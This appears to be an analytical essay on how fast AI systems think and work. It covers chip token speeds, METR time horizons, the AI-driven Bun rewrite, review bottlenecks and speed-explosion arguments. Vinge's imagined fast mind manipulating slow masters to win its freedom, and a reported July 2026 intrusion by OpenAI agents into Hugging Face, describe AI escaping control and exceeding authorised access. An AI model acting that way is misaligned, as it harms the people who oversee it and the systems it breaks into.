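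Smaller models generate tokens faster on the same kind of chip. The coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller relative of GPT-5.3-Codex, generates more than 1,000 tokens a second, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*. Cerebras advertises more than 2,000 tokens a second for Qwen3 Coder, which has 480 billion parameters. Cerebras claims 3,000 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which has 120 billion parameters, in insideHPC's *Cerebras Reports 3,000 Tokens Per Second Inference on OpenAI gpt-oss-120b Model* (2025).

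Most of these numbers come from companies promoting their own products, and "up to" figures are speeds under good conditions. They also leave out part of the wait. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* defines output speed as tokens per second after the first piece of the reply arrives, which excludes the time spent reading the prompt.

Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second still describes ordinary service well. The standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol runs at almost exactly that speed, and half of Kimi's providers are slower. But he presented the figure as a limit, and the fast version of Sol runs at 15 times that speed.

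Cerebras gets its speed by making a single chip out of an entire silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. The wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory beside its circuits, which can read it at 21 petabytes a second, more than 6,000 times the bandwidth of an H100. Sol is too big for one wafer, so each wafer holds several whole layers, and for every token the list of numbers passes through all the wafers in turn.

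The company blames the slowness of ordinary chips mainly on memory, but Erdil gives memory less weight. He expects doubling memory bandwidth to cut the time per token by at most 20% when the text is short, because the chips would still have to exchange results. He cites chips from the company Groq, which had about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100 but were only two or three times faster than the best Nvidia-based service.

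Judging by Cerebras' own numbers, he seems to be at least partly right. Reading a full wafer's memory takes about two microseconds, so even if Sol filled fifty wafers, reading every weight would take only a tenth of a millisecond. At 750 tokens a second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds. The rest of that time must go to arithmetic and to moving results within and between the wafers. Keeping whole layers on a wafer probably helps as much by reducing this movement as by speeding up the memory.

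Ordinary AI chips have also become quicker. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that OpenAI's newer flagship generates tokens up to eight times faster in Ultrafast mode than in standard mode on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. He gives no figure in tokens per second, so we can't compare this speed with Sol's on Cerebras. The gain came largely from software, which OpenAI tuned with the help of its own models.

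### Weights built into the chip

The Canadian start-up Taalas has gone furthest in sacrificing flexibility for speed. Its HC1 chip has the weights of one model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, built into the circuit, so it doesn't need to load them from memory. Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens a second for a single user in its own tests. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* puts this at almost ten times the speed of earlier systems.

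At that rate, a token takes 59 microseconds. The model has 32 layers, so each layer takes less than two microseconds, which is less than half the time Erdil's A100 needed for the smallest possible multiplication.

Llama 3.1 8B is a weak model by the standards of 2026, and it was already more than a year old when the chip appeared. Users can adjust it with small sets of additional weights, but running a better model requires a new chip. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives a simulated speed of 12,000 tokens a second for a model with 671 billion parameters spread over several such chips. If a real machine reached that speed, it would greatly weaken the objection that only small models can run this fast.

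### From 1.5 seconds to ten milliseconds

In 2025 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that even the fast systems of the time were far from any physical limit. He began with a demonstration in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Cerebras hardware wrote 1,500 tokens a second and finished its task in 1.5 seconds. He then listed ten ways to reduce the delay.

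Some proposals reduce the number of tokens. Programming languages suit human readers, and one designed for models could have a huge vocabulary in which a single token replaces many lines of code. Models also tend to write more than they need to when they reason, and developers could train them to be terse or to skip much of the writing. Other proposals reduce the computation for each token, for instance by merging several layers into one wide layer or by stopping early when a token is easy to predict. Several would change the hardware, through faster clocks with more cooling, weights built into the circuit, or chips that use light. The most radical proposal is to train a network directly as logic gates, without layers.

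Gwern wouldn't be surprised if all this cut the 1.5 seconds to ten milliseconds, a 150-fold improvement. Taalas has since tried one item on his list, building the weights into the circuit, and got an almost tenfold gain in speed on a smaller model. At 17,000 tokens a second, a model produces 170 tokens in ten milliseconds. That is enough for a short function in most current programming languages, but a complete program would also need the compact language Gwern imagines.

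Gwern's total is a guess, and the ten gains don't simply multiply. Merging layers, for example, achieves nothing on a chip that has no layers. Shrinking a model also tends to make it less able. Gwern proposes to compensate by running ten copies in parallel and picking the best result, which he thinks could match a model ten times bigger. But this works only if the copies make different mistakes and there is a way to recognise the best answer. A test can do that for a program, but often no such test exists for an essay or a business plan.

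He doubts that anyone will need complicated programs in milliseconds, but he wanted to correct the impression, which people get from watching a chatbot type, that human speed is the natural speed of thought. He points out that a battery-powered virtual-reality headset redraws its world every ten milliseconds. He adds that speed can replace intelligence in a contest. For example, a robot hand with a fast enough camera wins every game of rock-paper-scissors by detecting what its opponent is about to throw.

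### People talking, reading and typing

People speak at about 150 words a minute and read silently at perhaps 240. Erdil considers one word a second fast typing. In English, four tokens make roughly three words.

| | Words a second | Time for a 100,000-word novel |
|---|---|---|
| Quick typing | 1 | 28 hours |
| Speaking | 2.5 | 11 hours |
| Silent reading | 4 | 7 hours |
| Model at 54 tokens a second | 40 | 41 minutes |
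| Model at 750 tokens a second | 560 | 3 minutes |
| Model at 17,000 tokens a second | 12,750 | 8 seconds |

Erdil overestimated human reading speed when he described 50 tokens a second as not far from it. Even by his own conversion, in which 50 tokens make only 20 words, a model at that speed writes five times faster than most people read. At 750 tokens a second, someone trying to check everything a model writes falls behind almost immediately.

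Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. One of its examples is an expert typist who produces two words, or about ten characters, a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. By the same measure, a model at 54 tokens a second produces about 200 bits a second, and one at 750 produces about 2,800.

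The 10-bit figure can be criticized because it leaves out the work behind the typist's choices and depends on what the experimenter decides to count. If the exact timing and force of each keystroke mattered, as they do for a pianist, the figure would be higher for the same typing. But the choice of words is what matters for comparing written output.

### Thousands of tokens before an answer

Words per second would be a strange way to measure human thought, because a chess player may think for twenty minutes before making one move. Similarly, language models called reasoning models now write a long chain of working, most of which the user may never see, before they start on the answer.

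Writing out the working helps because each pass through the model has a fixed number of serial steps. With 100 layers and four multiplications in each, every token gets 400 steps, whether it is the word "the" or the decisive digit of a sum. A problem that needs more steps doesn't fit into one pass, but the model can write down an intermediate result and start the next pass from there. Over 5,000 tokens of working, it does two million multiplications in series.

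At 54 tokens a second, a model takes a minute and a half to write 5,000 tokens, and the user may see nothing during that time. At 750 tokens a second, it takes under seven seconds. DeepSeek V4 Pro can write up to 384,000 tokens in one reply, which would take 82 minutes at 78 tokens a second. Users can choose how much it reasons, from not at all to a maximum, so it may answer in a second or in an hour at the same token speed.

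A model with a lower token speed can finish first if it needs fewer tokens. A model that writes 100 tokens a second and needs 10,000 takes 100 seconds, while one that writes 50 a second and needs 2,000 takes 40. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than any other system in its index of coding agents, programs that write and test software by themselves. Astra is therefore quicker than its token speed alone would suggest, though an agent's total time also depends on how long it waits for tests and other tools.

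How useful each token is also matters. A commenter on Erdil's 2024 post calculated that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, more than a hundred times what a programmer usually writes. They conceded that the models of the time could produce little except routine code. Erdil replied that anyone can generate random tokens at enormous speed. GPT-4 was slower per token than GPT-3.5, but he thought it fair to say that GPT-4 "thinks faster" on a difficult task.

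The hundred-step rule allows a rough comparison of the chain's length in a brain and in a model. In the minute and a half that the 5,000 tokens take, a person's neurons can go through about 18,500 steps of five milliseconds each. The model's two million multiplications are more than a hundred times as many. But nobody knows how many multiplications a model needs to match one step in a brain, and much of the model's working may be repetition. Gwern thinks developers could cut a lot of it, which would make the models faster without changing the chips.

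## From fast thinking to finished work

At 54 tokens a second, a language model writes about forty times faster than a quick typist. It doesn't finish a programming job forty times sooner, because the job also includes running the program, waiting for tests and getting a colleague's approval. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

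1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose a programmer spends 80% of a two-hour job thinking and typing, and the other 20% waiting for tests. A machine that thinks and types forty times faster does its part in 2.4 minutes, but the tests still take 24 minutes, so the whole job is only about 4.5 times faster. Even if the thinking and typing took no time, the job would be only five times faster.

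### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measurements of AI on long tasks come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and are easy to mistake for running times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a four-hour horizon can complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, but it may need only a fraction of that time itself.

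For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here P is the AI's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and b describes how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the AI has an 80% chance at a one-hour task, a 50% chance at a four-hour task and a 20% chance at a sixteen-hour task. The formula does not include the AI's own running time.

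METR found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. That trend measures how quickly models improve, and a model with a longer horizon isn't necessarily faster.

Estimates of individual horizons are imprecise. METR (2026) gives about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter when an AI had to operate a computer by looking at the screen than when it worked on software. By May 2026 the tests were no longer hard enough to measure the best models, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

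METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that AIs are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The estimate is rough, and METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the company that runs the model and the software around it. METR attributes much of the advantage to AIs taking fewer steps, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up, and only part of it to faster writing. Much of the gain therefore comes from knowledge and skill rather than serial speed.

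"Several times faster" also somewhat overstates the AIs' advantage. METR's human testers start each task with about as much context as a new employee would have, and METR thinks professionals who already knew the project would be quicker. The comparison leaves out failures as well. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 faster might not have helped with the tasks it always failed.

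METR doesn't count many short tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand copies of the AI could do them simultaneously, like the unrelated letters in the office example. A long task in METR's sense is more like the ten-page story. For instance, a programmer may discover one fault in a complex system only after repairing another.

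A full METR evaluation needs about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish in a day. In practice, the evaluation takes at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks down, some tasks need repairs, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

### A year's work in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes one of the largest jobs AI agents have finished. Bun is a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. It was 535,496 lines of code in a programming language called Zig, and memory errors kept crashing it. Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, a language that catches many such errors before the program runs. He thought three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year. With copies of Anthropic's Claude, he did it in 11 days in May 2026.

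That is 33 times faster in calendar time, but the speed of a single copy explains little of the difference. About 64 copies worked at once at the peak, and together the copies wrote 690 million tokens over the 11 days, or 726 a second. If all 64 had run throughout, each would have averaged only 11 tokens a second, well below the standard speed of a leading model. The copies must have spent much of their time reading, waiting or idle.

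Comparing working hours gives a similar result. Three engineers working for a year put in perhaps 5,400 hours, while 64 copies running day and night for 11 days put in about 16,900. On Sumner's estimate, a copy therefore achieved about a third as much per hour as an engineer, or more if fewer than 64 copies ran for some of that time. In a typical group of four, one copy wrote the code, two only looked for mistakes, and the fourth applied the corrections. Most of the gain came from running many copies in parallel, without breaks.

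The job suited parallel work. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, and a copy could translate one of them without waiting for the others. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and a test suite with more than a million checks showed whether it did. But two minutes into the main run, some copies were undoing changes that others had not yet saved, so Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid the commands that caused this. The work then went too slowly, so he divided it among four groups of 16 copies, each group with its own version of the project files.

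The copies wrote the code quickly. On 4 May alone, they added nearly 800,000 lines, counting rewrites, but when they had written all the code, none of it worked. It took them until 14 May to fix the roughly 16,000 errors that stopped the program from building, get it to start, and make it pass the tests on six kinds of computer. Some of the delay came from a slow disk rather than slow thinking. Sumner had forgotten to pay for a faster one, and a single slow file search could freeze all reading from and writing to the disk for minutes.

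Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and nobody has tested his estimate that three engineers would need a year. It may even be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains why such projects overrun. While one team rewrites the program, colleagues keep adding features to the old version, and the team then has to move those too. A project planned for nine months can take more than two years. The old version hardly changes in 11 days, so a faster team also has less to move.

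The new version still took time to reach users. Sumner reports that the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired, and went through 11 rounds of security review. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code began using the new Bun on 17 June, about five weeks after the copies had finished. On 19 July, Willison (2026) found it running inside Claude Code on his machine, but Bun's developers had still not published it as a regular release.

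### When people have to check the work

Most companies can't test their products with a million automatic checks, so colleagues read one another's changes before accepting them. A developer submits changes as a "pull request", a bundle of new code for others to review and merge into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

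The company reached that point in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The requests also became larger, so developers had not just split the same work into smaller pieces. In the researchers' main estimate, AI accounts for a 1.46-fold increase. Two other methods put the average gain after a developer started using AI at 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but they consider its exact size uncertain.

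The number of requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because the company had more developers. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as much to check. People reviewed 68% of requests, down from 89%, and reviewers commented on 21%, down from 39%. AI automatically reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The researchers found no sudden drop in quality, but their measures, such as how often developers withdrew a change, only detect problems that appear quickly.

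The company produced more changes per month (higher throughput), but the average change took longer to go from first line to decision (higher latency). Requests written with AI spent about 20% longer in human review than comparable requests the same developer wrote without AI that month.

The study counts requests per month, so it can't separate serial speed from the number of copies running in parallel. Spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, while requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Developers may have run more copies at once, given each copy longer tasks, or both.

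### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect of AI further along the production process. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools privately. The gains shrank at almost every stage:

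| Stage | Output after adopting AI tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The study is best known for the contrast between a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases, but these figures don't cover the same tools. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work without supervision, because such agents can't release software directly. Without those agents, the rise in commits is 140%, still much larger than the rise in releases.

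Demirer and colleagues explain it by a "weak link": software needs both code and human effort, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, a measure of how easily one replaces the other, at 0.25. If code X and human effort H both start at 1 and have equal weight, that gives an output of

Y = (½ X⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With the same human effort, twice as much code raises output by 21%. Seventeen times as much raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the researchers' model has several such stages, but the example shows why writing code ever faster soon stops helping.

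The number of releases isn't a perfect measure of finished work, since a developer may put more into each one. App stores provide a partial check. New apps became more common in most of the four stores the researchers examined, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The additional apps may have been poor, or users may need longer to find them.

Like the study of the software company, this one measures throughput. It distinguishes between tools that suggest code as a developer types, agents that write alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A developer can give several jobs at once to agents that work alone, but the data don't show how many copies each person ran, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from parallel work.

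### Speed superintelligence and Vinge's dog

The AIs discussed so far have been fast in some ways and worse than people in others. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a "speed superintelligence" as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. He used "collective superintelligence" for a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind. Sumner's 64 copies were far from superintelligent, but their advantage was collective.

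The definition assumes that the system can already do whatever a person can. Without that ability, speed may be worth very little. Vinge suggested this in a 1993 essay on the technological singularity, when he asked whether a very fast dog would ever reach a human insight. He called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity", and thought that strong superhumanity would take more than a higher clock speed.

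The dog can't build on what it has done. It has no language in which to record a discovery, so its last century may be much like its first. People can build on earlier work, and human societies have gone from stone tools to reactors this way with much the same brains. GPT-5's record on METR's tasks is mixed in this respect. It failed some tasks on every attempt but sometimes solved others on a second or third, and extra speed makes such attempts quicker.

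Vinge thought that weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Given years, he thought, the prisoner would surely find a way to give the masters helpful advice that also led to freedom. Each of those years would last about half a minute for the masters.

### Do fast minds have to wait for experiments?

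The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks people expect too much from fast thought. In *Thinkism*, an essay on The Technium, he uses the title word for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He quotes a prediction that a new superhuman AI will work out how proteins fold within hours, order proteins by post, and have working nanotechnology within days. Kelly expects little to happen the day after such an AI appears.

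Kelly's main example is ageing. He argues that nobody can learn how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Researchers have to run experiments, and an experiment on a living organism takes days, months or years, however quickly anyone thinks. Particle physicists likewise can't learn anything new about some questions until engineers have built a collider. Simulations run faster than nature, but scientists still have to test them against it. Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science, and objects only to the idea that it would do so instantly.

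In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that a better mind would need far fewer observations. He imagines a world where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern, one star a second. After six weeks the pattern amounts to about four million bits, which turn out to form a picture, and then it stops for ten years.

The people in the story use those years to develop theories about the picture. By the time the second picture begins, two main theories remain, and its first 128 digits count heavily against one of them. Over the following pictures, physicists work out much of the physics of the senders' world. The senders turn out to be slow-witted beings who are running humanity as a simulation. Humans eventually get access to the senders' computer network, order materials from their laboratories, and build machines in their world. This takes three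 of the senders' days, or half a billion human years, from the start of real conversation.

Yudkowsky argues that not even Einstein came close to using evidence efficiently. Each additional binary digit of data can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but people never get near that limit. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

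A story can't show that such minds would succeed, because its author decides what happens. This one also relies on fitting half a billion years into three days, a speed ratio of about 60 billion. That is 6,000 times the ratio Bostrom gave between clock rates and firing rates. At Yudkowsky and Soares's later figure of 10,000, a fast mind would get 82 years of thought in three days, about a human lifetime.

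A computational physicist analyzed the apple example in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Under Newton's law, masses attract each other, but two apples in a video fall side by side without visibly approaching. The attraction between them is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Measuring such a force took a dedicated apparatus with a 160-kilogram ball, protected from wind and vibration. The essay's pictures of an apple and of grass were computer-generated without using Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity. The physicist concluded that an AI could have discovered the laws of physics much faster than people did with the same information, but would still have needed the experiments.

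Yudkowsky's claim was weaker than the one disputed in this reply. He wrote that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, perhaps as a less likely hypothesis than Newton's theory, not that it would know general relativity was true. A commenter added that Einstein's equations are short when written as mathematics, so a mind better at mathematics might not find them exotic. But curing a disease or building a machine requires knowing which hypothesis is right, and three frames are far too little evidence for that.

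The dispute looks narrower when thinking and experiments have separate terms:

total time = thinking time / speed-up + number of experiments × time per experiment

Suppose a project needs five years of thought and ten six-month experiments, each depending on the one before. People finish it in ten years. A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster but runs the same experiments finishes in five years and about four hours. If it also chooses experiments well enough to need only two, it finishes in about a year. Kelly is right that thought can't shorten an experiment on a living cell, but Yudkowsky argues that it can make most experiments unnecessary. The number it could eliminate varies between sciences.

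Protein folding, the subject of the prediction that Kelly mocked, supports both of them. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months or years. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. The fast humans in Yudkowsky's story also benefit from experiments that slower beings have already done, because they read the senders' physics papers.

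In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, focus more on delays in society. They distinguish progress in AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting them. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, because people and organisations change their habits slowly. Where mistakes are dangerous, developers also have to learn from real use in small steps, as the makers of self-driving cars have done.

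The app stores fit this view, since developers supplied more apps but app use did not rise. Bun fits it less well, because users of Claude Code received the new version in an ordinary update and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Adoption is slow when people have to change how they work, but AI can also replace the internal code of a product they already use.

### Nine days in July

Delays in adoption limit AI only where people can decide whether to use it. The target of an AI attack has no such choice, and delays by defenders help the attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report and press accounts from August and September, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

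The disclosure came three days after the attack ended, and OpenAI's finding came nine days after the attack began. A person can press a button within 300 milliseconds of a signal, but an organisation takes longer to respond because it has to notice that something is wrong, investigate and agree on what happened. These dates don't show when Hugging Face's staff first saw the intrusion or began to defend against it, so they may have responded long before the announcement.

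A single model running at 54 tokens a second can write 42 million tokens in nine days, or about 315 novels. In the same nine days, a mind that thought 10,000 times faster than a person would have the equivalent of nearly 250 years to think.

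## When AI systems do the research

Yudkowsky's remark about the map and the territory depends on research speed and operating speed having different causes. This stops being true once AI systems do the research, because how fast they run then affects how soon they make the next discovery. If that discovery makes them faster, the one after it may come sooner still. Several writers have argued that such a loop could drive computer speeds towards infinity within a few years.

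### The speed explosion

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, published an early version of the argument in 1985. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford describes it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In Solomonoff's differential equations, artificial researchers speed up Moore's law, the regular growth in chips' computing power. Better chips can run more artificial researchers, who improve the chips faster.

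Yudkowsky needed only arithmetic for the version in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years while people design them, and that AI systems which think at human speed then take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. After it they think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one year, and the two years' worth after that in six months:

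2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

The sum has infinitely many terms, but each one covers only half the remaining distance to four. After ten doublings, the systems are 1,024 times faster than at the start, and less than a day and a half of the four years remains. After twenty, they are a million times faster, and two minutes remain.

The philosopher David Chalmers called this a "speed explosion" in *The Singularity* (2010) and pointed out that it could happen without an intelligence explosion, or the other way around. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter asked what the participants would notice. Each doubling of speed would take them two years of their own thinking, so the twentieth would feel as long as the first. If a whole society lived inside the computers, its members would not notice any acceleration, but the outside world would seem to slow almost to a halt.

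### What the series assumes

The four-year total assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last. If each takes one and a half times as much as the last, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of eight years. If each takes twice as much, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years, as it did when people did the research. If each takes three times as much, the doublings take two years, then three, then four and a half, and progress slows even though the machines keep getting faster.

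Research tends to get harder. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to maintain steady growth.

The series also assumes that only thinking takes time. Suppose the first two years consist of 18 months of thinking and six months in which a factory makes the new chips. The thinking for all the doublings adds up to three years, but the factory needs six months every time, so ten doublings take eight years. After that, each doubling takes barely more than six months. Computers would still quadruple in speed every year, compared with a 1.4-fold gain when people designed them. But the growth would be exponential, so speed would never become infinite. Factory time limits the growth rate here, much as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's pile.

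Ord makes this point more generally. He calls the time needed for one trip round the loop the generation time, and shows that, however large the improvement in each round, capability can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If an AI became ten times better in one six-month round, a thousand times better in the next and a billion times better in the one after, its capability would still be finite on every date. Equations that treat improvement as continuous leave out the rounds, and therefore this limit.

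Ord also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without ever becoming infinite. For example, if capability A improves at a rate of A × log A, then log A grows exponentially. He doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability. The practical question is how long the acceleration lasts, and he expects it to end when nobody can shorten the generation time any further.

The early arguments were mostly about chips, but those of 2026 are mostly about software, because a company can start using a better program almost immediately, while new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for concentrating on software. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. But each generation of software takes time too,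 since training a leading model can take three months or more. If every generation needed a new training run that long, there could be at most four generations a year.

### What fast thought leaves over

Amdahl's law, which limited the speedup of the programmer's two-hour job, also applies to research. If half of research time is thinking and that half goes 1,000 times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 1,000), or just under two. If 90% is thinking, the factor is just under ten.

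| Share of research time that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

In the middle column of the first row, a two-year project shrinks to one year and about nine hours. Another thousandfold increase in thinking speed would save less than nine hours, but halving the waiting time would save six months.

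In AI research, much of that waiting is for computers. Researchers share a limited supply of chips, which they need both for long training runs and for trying out ideas on smaller models. An AI system that thinks 1,000 times faster can propose 1,000 times as many experiments in a week, but the company's chips can't run any more of them than before. The system also runs on chips, which the company can't use for experiments at the same time.

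Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether a lack of computing power would prevent an explosion. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't cause one. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and they may get better at it. Training data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, though, models can learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check whether each one succeeded.

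People's decisions also take time. Somebody has to decide which project gets the chips and whether a new model is safe enough to use, even inside the company. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, as a way to picture technology moving ten times faster while people don't.

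### Why a million copies are not a million times faster

A company that can't make its AI think faster can still run more copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of expert researchers. That would raise throughput but not serial speed, so a series of insights that each build on the last would take as long as before.

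Researchers working in parallel may duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. Economists allow for this with an exponent, usually written λ, on the amount of research effort. If λ is 0.5, 100 times as many researchers make progress only ten times faster. Raising everyone's serial speed a hundredfold avoids this loss, because the results they wait for also arrive 100 times sooner.

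The serial part of the work may also belong to a person. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a task as a large number of small decisions. The AI can handle the routine ones, but a fraction ν are novel, meaning that it can't guess what the person wants. The person has to specify these, check the output, correct errors and divide up the work. If each of these costs grows with the number of decisions E, the total human effort is

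H = (ν + c₁ + c₂ + c₃) × E

where the c's stand for checking, correcting and dividing. With 30% novel decisions, 5% for checking and a minute per decision, a task with 1,000 decisions needs 350 minutes of a person's time, and a task twice as long needs 700. A better AI lowers the percentages, but the number of copies doesn't appear in the formula at all. If human judgement makes up a tenth of the work, no number of copies can speed up the whole by more than ten times.

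Long tasks are hard to complete without a person checking the work along the way. If a task has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 37% of the time.

Liang acknowledges that his assumptions build in the proportionality, and his simulations only restate it. He names several ways it could fail. Automatic tests could reduce checking to almost nothing, and an AI that learned during the task would meet fewer and fewer novel decisions. He considers such learning the most likely way for his model to be wrong. AI research also suits machines better than most work, because researchers can often test whether a change improved a model. If an AI could supply the judgement itself, the formula would no longer include the person. The chain of dependent insights would remain, but it would move at the AI's serial speed.

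### Ways round a bottleneck

Amdahl's law treats the share of waiting as fixed, but a capable system could try to reduce the waiting. In the two-year project, thinking 1,000 times faster only doubles the speed of research. If the AI also eliminated three quarters of the waiting, the project would take about three months, or eight times the original speed.

Chan and colleagues mention several possible ways to reduce the waiting. Developers can improve one model repeatedly after its main training instead of starting a new run each time. More efficient training would reach a given level of ability sooner. In some situations, AI systems can also predict better than experts which research ideas will work, and a laboratory that picks better ideas needs fewer experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares described this kind of response when they wrote that very fast minds would notice they were waiting and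 try to wait less.

Chan and colleagues write that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes could hold back progress, and that it is unclear how far these workarounds can go. Each workaround has to be invented and tested, partly on the same scarce chips, and removing the longest delay makes the next longest one the limit. The reply gives a good reason not to treat today's waiting time as permanent, but it doesn't show that waiting time will fall towards zero, as the speed explosion requires.

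### Anthropic's numbers

Most of the evidence on AI-driven research comes from Anthropic, and its figures measure different things. The most dramatic is a 52-fold gain in operating speed, measured on a piece of training code after Claude had worked on it. If running such code took up a fifth of a research project's time, and nothing else changed, this gain would speed up the project by about 24%.

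According to Chan and colleagues, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Claude leads work when it completes it with only high-level human supervision. These figures should be treated with caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if that 26% had taken no time and everything else had gone on as before, research would have become only about 1.35 times faster. But Claude also helps with the other 74%, so the share alone is weak evidence that research has sped up either a lot or a little.

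Claude's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to infer from these figures how much more research each person got done. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, which is a large assumption because AI may write longer code. He then applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

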